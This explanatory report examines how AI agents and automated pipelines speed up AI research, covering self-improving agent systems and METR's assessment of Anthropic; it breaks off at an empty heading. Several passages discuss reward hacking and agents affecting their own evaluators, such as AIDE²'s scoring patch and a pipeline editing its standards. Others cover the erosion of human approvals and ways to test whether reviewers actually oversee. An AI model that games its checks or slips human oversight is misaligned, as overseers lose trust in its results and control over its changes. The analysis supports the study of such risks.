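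The idea that choosing experiments well depends on general capability is also an assumption. It is reasonable for agents that must design and interpret a whole series of experiments, since newer general models have done much better at this. It is less certain for predicting results alone, where Mule and colleagues found that small models trained only for that task performed as well as frontier models. A lab with enough past results to train on, and people to decide which questions to ask, could therefore choose experiments better without waiting for a better general model.

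## What general AI agents add to research

General research agents can do much of the work of connecting narrow tools. A lab could have a good narrow tool for every step of the research loop and still need people to write the evaluators, repair broken code, notice when a result looks wrong and set up the next search.

### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model plus a program that lets it use a computer. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or start a training run. The program runs it and shows the model the output, and the model writes its next command. This can go on for hours or days, with the model revising its plan as results come in. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, agents on long projects keep notes on what they have tried.

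Anthropic reports that a routine software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs, changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. A narrow research optimizer has to be told which code to improve, and finding that out was most of the work in this case.

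| Step of the research loop | With an optimizer such as AlphaEvolve | With a general research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | People | People set the goal, and the agent picks smaller questions within it |
| Propose a change | The tool, within marked code | The agent, wherever it has access |
| Implement it | The tool | The agent, which can also repair the software around it |
| Run it | The tool, in a setup that people built | The agent, which can build the setup |
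| Score it | An evaluator that people wrote | The same, or tests that the agent writes |
| Interpret the result | Mostly people | The agent first, then people |
| Adopt the change | People | Mostly people |

The difference between a general agent and a narrow tool matters most when the first plan is wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that many details of an experiment become clear only once it is under way. A person using an optimizer then has to stop the search, rewrite the problem statement or the evaluator, and start again, whereas an agent can change its plan and continue.

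Agents used to be poor at sustained research work. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that models did better than people on RE-Bench for the first two hours and then fell behind. RE-Bench is the testing organisation METR's set of self-contained research tasks with easily checked answers.

### Tasks with a ready score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, with the goal and the score fixed in advance. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

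Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models start from the same code. The human figure is for one working day, and a person might achieve much more in a month. The task is also as narrow as a kernel search, although a general model performs it.

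A broader test came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) first tested agents on a single problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then had similar agents work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information.

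For each failure, four agents first wrote a literature survey. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score for it. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it. The agents shared their results and began the next attempt.

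On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If the untrained model scored 40 percent and the trained one 70, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. For shares of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't score well by working only on the easiest one. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

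According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't test and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

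Anthropic's headline figures for deception show an even larger difference, with agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people closing 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent used about $4 of model time an hour and the researchers were paid $150.

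In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents still relied on human research, because they all read the same kind of literature survey. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. In a single run without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent.

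One part of the study comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training, but that training also had to address many problems that the ten tests don't cover.

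All of this depended on benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear score and are hard to supervise. Agents and people could then miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a system was safe.

### When agents can't see the final score

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve the way a model learns or only adjust the settings around it. Agents received the code of ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm or related method. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve a project's code and could check a quick, approximate score as often as it liked. The revised code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent had never had access to scored the resulting model.

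On the scale used, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm and 1.0 is the best value the measure allows. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm or there was no usable result. A score of 0.250 can be a better result than it looks, because 1.0 is probably out of reach on some tasks. On one task, a score of 1.0 would require a small model to solve every problem in a programming test where the original version solves 12.7 percent.

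Of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 changed only things like training length, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes caused the higher scores. Without one task, where several agents got perfect scores by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitation, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

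Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning itself from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents' caution therefore depended partly on how much computing they could use for reasoning.

Chi and colleagues consider learning algorithms the most important target for recursive self-improvement, because every later training run benefits from a better algorithm. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than recipes, which is evidence against that ranking, at least for small models.

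A few submissions did work that AlphaEvolve leaves to its users. One task was to combine 72 versions of an image-recognition model into one. An agent built its own evaluator, which is one of the things an automated search needs. The evaluator cut the time for testing a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38, and the agent used it to compare five methods. The gains were small, with accuracy rising from 68.6 percent to 70.1 at best.

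### OpenAI's research intern

Most requests researchers make in their daily work don't come with a score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines such an intern as one that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

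OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. This shows limited autonomy, though it is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which requires human direction.

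OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence that they do little planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The planned move from intern to researcher is therefore partly an increase in autonomy.

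### Better work on each task, or fewer handovers

A general model could speed up research in two ways. It may do each task better, because knowledge from one area helps in another. It may also remove handovers, where one tool or person stops and another has to take over.

Suppose a project has six tasks that each take a tool one hour, and between tasks people need four hours to check the result and set up the next one. The five handovers take 20 hours, so the project takes 26. A tool that did every task twice as fast would cut this to 23 hours. An agent that was no faster at any task but needed no handovers would finish in six hours.

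Handovers also give people a chance to catch mistakes. If an agent gets each task right 90 percent of the time and every task depends on the one before, it completes all six correctly only 53 percent of the time. The interventions at OpenAI suggest agents still need some of these checks. In the shadow evaluations, agents carried out almost the whole process without handovers but produced papers that the reviewers rejected.

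There is direct evidence that generality can improve work on a single task. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor specialised in finding ways to multiply matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, it found improvements only in binary arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind (2025). AlphaEvolve, which is not specialised in matrices, went further and improved the best known methods for 14 matrix-multiplication problems. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added literature research to a similar search. The best score rose from 2.735 to 2.981 on a circle-packing problem and from 0.797 to 0.815 on a molecular prediction task.

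There is less evidence on handovers. One example is the crash that Claude traced in two hours. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for a colleague, but neither case shows how much agents speed up a whole research project.

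### Whether narrow tools depend on general models

A lab that used only narrow tools might still depend on progress in general AI, because tools such as AlphaEvolve get their suggestions from a general language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that this kind of search uses a pretrained model's existing abilities, without training it on the target problem. If better general models produce better suggestions, progress in narrow tools depends on progress in general models, even if no general agent runs the research.

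One way to test this argument is to compare tools with and without a language model. AlphaChip has none, but it does a different job from AlphaEvolve, so comparing those two is a weak test. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of tool on the task from Karpathy's autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time to improve a small model through five-minute training runs, and the researchers repeated every test three times.

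Two of the classical methods were TPE, which favours settings similar to those that worked before, and CMA-ES, which samples settings around a centre that it shifts towards the best results. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which a language model may overrule CMA-ES in 30 percent of trials. The starting loss was about 0.991, and lower is better.

| Method | Language model | What it could change | Average best loss |
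|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | None | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES | None | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Random choice | None | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | The training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | The training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9766 |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

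A language model was unnecessary for choosing among listed settings and could make the results worse. The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random choice because it tried little beyond its starting point. Two other methods that used a language model proposed settings that ran out of memory about as often as random choice did.

The agent with Opus 4.6 came within 0.0002 of TPE when it could edit the code. Results varied by about 0.002 between repetitions, so this is effectively a tie, as is the small Centaur's apparent lead over TPE. Only Centaur with Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead, and it combined a general model with a classical tool.

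TPE and CMA-ES tuned settings in a program that people had written, within ranges the researchers chose, and neither could add a component that those settings didn't cover. Recursive's system, which could rewrite the code, reached a loss of 0.9109 on the same kind of five-minute task. The comparison is rough because Recursive ran a larger search and may have used different hardware, but the gap is far wider than any in the table.

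Much of what language models do in a code search is also simple tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit. As *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out, an agent that only adjusts numbers offers little beyond classical tools. In the 121 runs, the edits most likely to raise the score brought in outside libraries, made the program more efficient or changed its structure. TPE, a classical tuning method, can't make those edits because they require writing new code.

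The argument therefore holds only for tools that write code, not for those that choose from a list. Even tools that write code don't always need a leading general model. *CodeEvolve* beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model, but only when all the parts of its search were switched on. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent with a 0.8-billion-parameter model barely improved the training code. With 27 billion parameters it made clear progress, and with Opus 4.6 it matched the classical tools. If general models stopped improving, developers could still build better searches around the existing ones, but they would lose the gains that come from better models.

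## When a pipeline of narrow tools becomes a research agent

A lab can also connect its narrow tools so that the output of one starts the next without anyone stepping in. Each tool is still narrow, but the pipeline may do the work of a general research agent, depending mainly on which decisions people still make.

### Four tools and five approvals

Suppose a lab wants to cut the cost of training its next language model and has four tools.

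- A kernel optimizer searches for faster versions of the kernels that training relies on.
- A data-mixture search trains small models on different proportions of web text, code and mathematics, and looks for the proportions that give the lowest validation loss.
- An experiment ranker takes a list of possible experiments and predicts which will save the most for the computing they need.
- A scheduler assigns jobs to the lab's GPUs.

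In a pipeline of narrow tools, a researcher approves every handover from one tool to the next. She picks an experiment from the ranker's list, lets the scheduler allocate 500 GPU-hours to it, reads the result, and decides what the ranker should learn from it. If the ranker keeps predicting badly, she retrains it. Once she is convinced that a new kernel or mixture works, she adds it to the recipe for the next model.

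She therefore controls the next goal, the spending, what the pipeline stores, changes to the tools, and adoption. Waiting for her decisions slows the lab. If a round of experiments takes six hours and she reviews results once each working day, the lab completes five rounds a week instead of the 28 it could complete without waiting.

### Removing the approvals one at a time

Approval of spending is the easiest for a researcher to give up. She sets a monthly limit of 20,000 GPU-hours, and the scheduler starts any experiment she has chosen as long as total use stays below it. The pipeline can now waste more money before anyone notices, but she still decides what the lab studies. The lab saves little time, because she still has to pick each experiment.

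Next, the lab lets the ranker's first choice start automatically. If researchers write the whole list, the pipeline stops when it reaches the end, but if a language model can add to the list, the pipeline can start work that nobody asked for. After a kernel gets faster, for example, the model may find that the chips now wait for data, and add an experiment on data loading. The researcher still set the overall goal of cheaper training, but the pipeline sets the smaller goals under it. It can also now run all 28 rounds a week.

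The third approval concerns memory. The pipeline now stores every result and updates the ranker's predictions itself. This should improve its choices if the results are sound. But if an early test set contained too much code and made code-heavy mixtures look better than they were, the ranker would favour such mixtures in every later round. The researcher would have to search the log of past results to find out why, because reading the program would not explain it.

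Once the fourth approval is gone, the pipeline may retrain the ranker or rewrite the scheduler's rules, and keep the versions that score better. If the ranker's score is the share of its picks that succeed, the winning version may be one that picks only safe, tiny improvements. The danger grows if the pipeline can also edit the evaluators, because it could then lower the standard it has to meet. The main distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, is between "bounded self-refinement", which is improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement.

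The last approval to be removed is the one for adoption. Before this step, the pipeline's work ended in a recommendation. Without that approval, the winning kernels and mixtures go straight into the next model's training. If that model then writes the ranker's list, each improvement feeds into the search for the next. This step adds little to the pipeline's agency, because the pipeline decides nothing new within a round. But it closes the feedback loop and makes mistakes expensive, since the lab may discover a bad mixture only after a full training run.

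Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three levels of autonomy by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, the system gets its feedback automatically, for example from a test score, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. The lab in the example starts at the first level and reaches the third only when it stops requiring human approval to adopt a change.

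Most of the changes that turn a pipeline into a research agent happen within the survey's middle level. That level includes both a pipeline that works through a fixed list and one that sets its own smaller goals, remembers its results and rewrites its own ranker. Nearly all the papers in the survey are at this level too, so readers can learn little from a system's level about how much it decides. The survey's second scale, which classifies systems by what they improve, captures some of the difference. The survey also leaves out AI companies' unpublished internal work.

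### When the whole counts as an agent

Chen, Wang and Qu define an agent as a language-model system that pursues a goal by observing what happens, choosing actions and repeating this until it reaches a stopping condition. The definition is hard to apply to the pipeline because no single part does all of this. The ranker chooses actions, the scheduler carries them out and the search tools observe what happens. Testing how the whole pipeline behaves avoids this difficulty.

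One test is whether the results of one round change what kind of work the pipeline does in the next. A script that runs all four tools every night in the same order and installs the best results could run for years without approvals, but it fails this test because it does the same kind of work whatever the results.

Another test is to see what the system does when its usual method fails. Suppose the data-mixture search keeps failing because a file is corrupt. A chain of tools reports an error and stops, while an agent repairs the file or tries to cut training costs in some other way. This ability is useful, but it might also lead the system to bypass a spending limit.

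One way to test whether a human reviewer is directing a pipeline is to replace her with a program that always answers yes. If the pipeline behaves as before, only faster, she was not directing it. The clearest case is a reviewer who approves everything unread. The lab nominally has a human in the loop, but she only adds delay.

A reviewer who approves every proposal because they are all good leaves the same records as one who would approve bad proposals too. The lab can tell the two apart by planting bad proposals, for example 20 of them. If the reviewer approves all 20, her true rejection rate for such proposals is probably below 14 percent, because a reviewer who rejected 14 percent would approve all 20 only about one time in 20.

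It is harder to tell whether a person is in charge of a pipeline when she has many requests to approve. A careful reviewer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will probably stop a job that would use far too much computing, but she is unlikely to spot a flaw in a test set. She then controls the spending but not the research, so whether a person is in charge can differ from one approval to the next.

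*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead defines each controlling role in its design for a self-improving system by what the holder may read and write, so that a person or a model can fill it. This makes permissions easy to audit, but it doesn't show whether the person in a role uses them, which planted proposals do measure.

### Whether efficiency favours closing the loop

Drexler argues that coordination is just one more task. If so, the coordinator can have a limited job like any other tool, and connecting the tools does not have to create an agent. But dividing the work among separate tools is not enough to prevent agency, even if the four tools come from four companies and none of those companies has cheaper training as its goal. If the ranker reorders its list whenever an experiment fails, the pipeline as a whole gets around obstacles even though no part of it contains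 a plan. Limits on the coordinator, such as a fixed list, a budget and an end date, do more to prevent agency than dividing the work does.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler mentions the view that today's many tools will almost inevitably collapse into a single opaque agent with a will of its own. He answers that people are working hard to prevent this and that their efforts are probably enough. He also claims that open, steerable systems offer equal practical value at lower risk, but he doesn't compare the two in practice.

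In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern disputes the claim of equal value. The essay considers a proposal to confine AI to calculation and have people approve and carry out every action, much as the lab does at first. Gwern argues that such tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn, because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Applied to the lab, the argument is that choosing an experiment is an action, and a ranker that can act on its choices gets more practice at choosing. The lab's ranker learns from 28 rounds a week, while a competitor's ranker that waits for approval learns from five.

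*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. To find the best plan, a tool must make good use of its controller's resources, which include the tool itself. If the researcher asked the scheduler how to complete as many rounds as possible, it could correctly answer that her daily review causes the longest delay and recommend dropping it, even if it had no desire for independence.

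Critics of Gwern's argument accept that agents are useful but expect tools and agents to specialise. For example, a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict fixed data, and an agent can then use the finished model. Another reply is that many levels of autonomy exist between only giving advice and acting with full autonomy. High-frequency trading programs, for instance, act without approval, but only within tight limits. So efficiency may favour removing some approvals without favouring open-ended goals.

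The pressure to remove approvals also depends on how long each round takes. Daily reviews cut the number of rounds by more than four fifths when a round takes six hours, but waiting a day for approval adds only about 14 percent to a week-long round. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for kernels and small training runs and weakest for adoption, where a review may take hours and a mistake may waste an entire training run.

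### Systems near the line

Sakana AI's AI Scientist carries out several research steps without a person approving each one. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, it comes up with ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it, all for about $15 a paper. Its output is a paper, so a person still has to apply any useful findings to the next model. The low price is also little guide to the papers' quality. In ResearchArena, a later test of other agents, automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the code and results showed that this rating was too generous.

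A-Evolve-Training went further by changing a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. It suggested changes to the data and the recipe, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the top human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system found that new versions were setting records on its internal score without improving on the external one, so it began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a version. Blocking the usual route is meant to reveal this sort of adjustment, although people had still set the objective and the range of possible changes.

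The next two systems rewrite the program around a language model without changing the model itself. The first, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead.

The system began with a simple coding agent that had a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version analysed its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the copy ran and could still edit code, it joined an archive of possible parents. After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 20 percent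 at the start. Its new features included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

Improved versions of the agent also seem to have been better at making the next improvement. In a control experiment where the original agent made every change, gains came early and then tapered off quickly. The improved versions probably did better because editing a coding agent is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't apply to agents built for other tasks, since an agent that gets better at poetry won't get better at editing its own code.

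They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that wrote its instructions for improvement, whereas their system can change its own. The methods their system developed while working on paper reviews and robotics also helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics, but they caution that this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. It thus treats skill at a task separately from skill at producing better agents.

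*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI research. Weco AI's system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code on a set of AI research tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's program and keeps the new version if it has a higher average score on hidden data.

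AIDE² ran by itself for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent.

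| Decision | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Next change | The agent, based on its own test results | A separate agent that people built |
| Spending | People set the number of rounds | People set a budget for each task |
| Memory | An archive of working versions | Earlier versions and their scores |
| Changes to its own parts | The agent's code, but not the model or the rules of the archive | The inner agent's code, but not the outer agent or the models |
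| Adoption | Working versions join the archive automatically | A version with a higher hidden score replaces the old one automatically |

One accepted change shows how hard it is to keep an agent from affecting its evaluator. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever any test case failed, and the new agent included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch was sensible, but it meant the agent's code could affect how its work was scored.

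Weco's human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, so the seven improvements don't show that a better agent is better at making the next one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call an ignition test. They took the version that AIDE² had accepted at step 47 and tried to improve it in six new runs of 50 steps. The human-built agent wrote the changes in three runs, and the step-47 version wrote them in the other three. The final scores averaged 0.782 with the human-built agent and 0.780 with the step-47 version. The runs using the step-47 version neared their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent. The researchers consider the results inconclusive because there were so few runs, and more would have been prohibitively expensive.

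### What the checking costs

When a lab stops requiring a person's approval, something else usually has to check the work. In 69 percent of the 45 recent self-improving systems Tan and colleagues surveyed, the improvement loop relies on a target a machine can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. But these checks can take a lot of resources. In AIDE², evaluating a rewrite took far more resources than proposing it.

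*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studied agents that try to improve while they work through a series of programming and command-line tasks. It measured the "tax", which is the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses to improve itself instead of doing its tasks. Most of these tokens went to verification, which here means running old and new versions on finished tasks to decide which to keep. Verification made up 74.8 percent of the tax in a method called Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent in EvoSkill and 93.6 percent in RRSI.

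These are shares of the tokens used for improvement, not of all tokens. RRSI used 2,727 million tokens in total, including 1,770.5 million for improvement, so verification took about 61 percent of the total and the tasks themselves about 35 percent. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck versions it already had and 182 million on its assigned tasks.

In a much simpler method, the model revised a short note of advice to itself after failures and used the note in later tasks without testing whether it helped. This method matched or beat the accuracy of all three more complex methods in every setting and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average.

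The results cover two language models and a single order of the command-line tasks, and repeated runs might change the ranking. Token counts don't translate directly into money, since providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. None of the methods changed a model's weights. The agent can replace a bad note after the next few tasks, so an unchecked note carries little risk. The lab in the example would take a much larger risk by training its next model on an untested data mixture.

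## What has sped up research inside AI companies so far

Published experiments in self-improvement mostly use small models or rewrite only the software around a model. AI companies do their most important research in private, so outsiders have had little evidence of how much AI speeds it up. The most detailed outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the organisation behind the RE-Bench tasks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than working by itself.

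### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

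Anthropic gave METR data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

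In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that omitting them made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Anthropic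 was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in how people read the result.

### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, AECI, also combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the newer trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

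METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is less precise. Most of the team believed that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, rather than a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

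One larger model can produce a jump, but a steeper slope means that improvements continue at a faster rate. Both may have happened. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. Two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models and may be other versions of the same underlying models, in which case the graph contains fewer independent results than it appears to.

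### What the confidence interval leaves out

According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions is how task difficulty is distributed. An index of this kind has no natural unit like a metre or a second. The size of a new model's advance therefore depends on how much harder the tasks that only the newest models can solve are assumed to be. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

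The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. AECI may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic.

All these figures describe tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, agents handled the engineering far better than the open-ended research. The index could also understate progress. METR observes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet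 immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could have contributed to its progress but didn't grow fast enough to explain the speedup. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

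If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, this means that AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. If AI helped no more than it did before October 2025, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one. The additional help from AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

The 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

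The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. The best scores in the industry had begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models improved faster after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration came later but was about the same size. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

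Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. If Anthropic sped up because it was catching up on a new training method, its pace should settle at the new level, but if better assistants are the cause, the pace should keep rising as they improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which would favour better assistants as the cause, but it lists them only as a reason why its estimate might be too low. METR also saw Anthropic's records of progress in reinforcement learning, which bear directly on the question, but outsiders can't check how it weighed them.

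### Anthropic's own estimates

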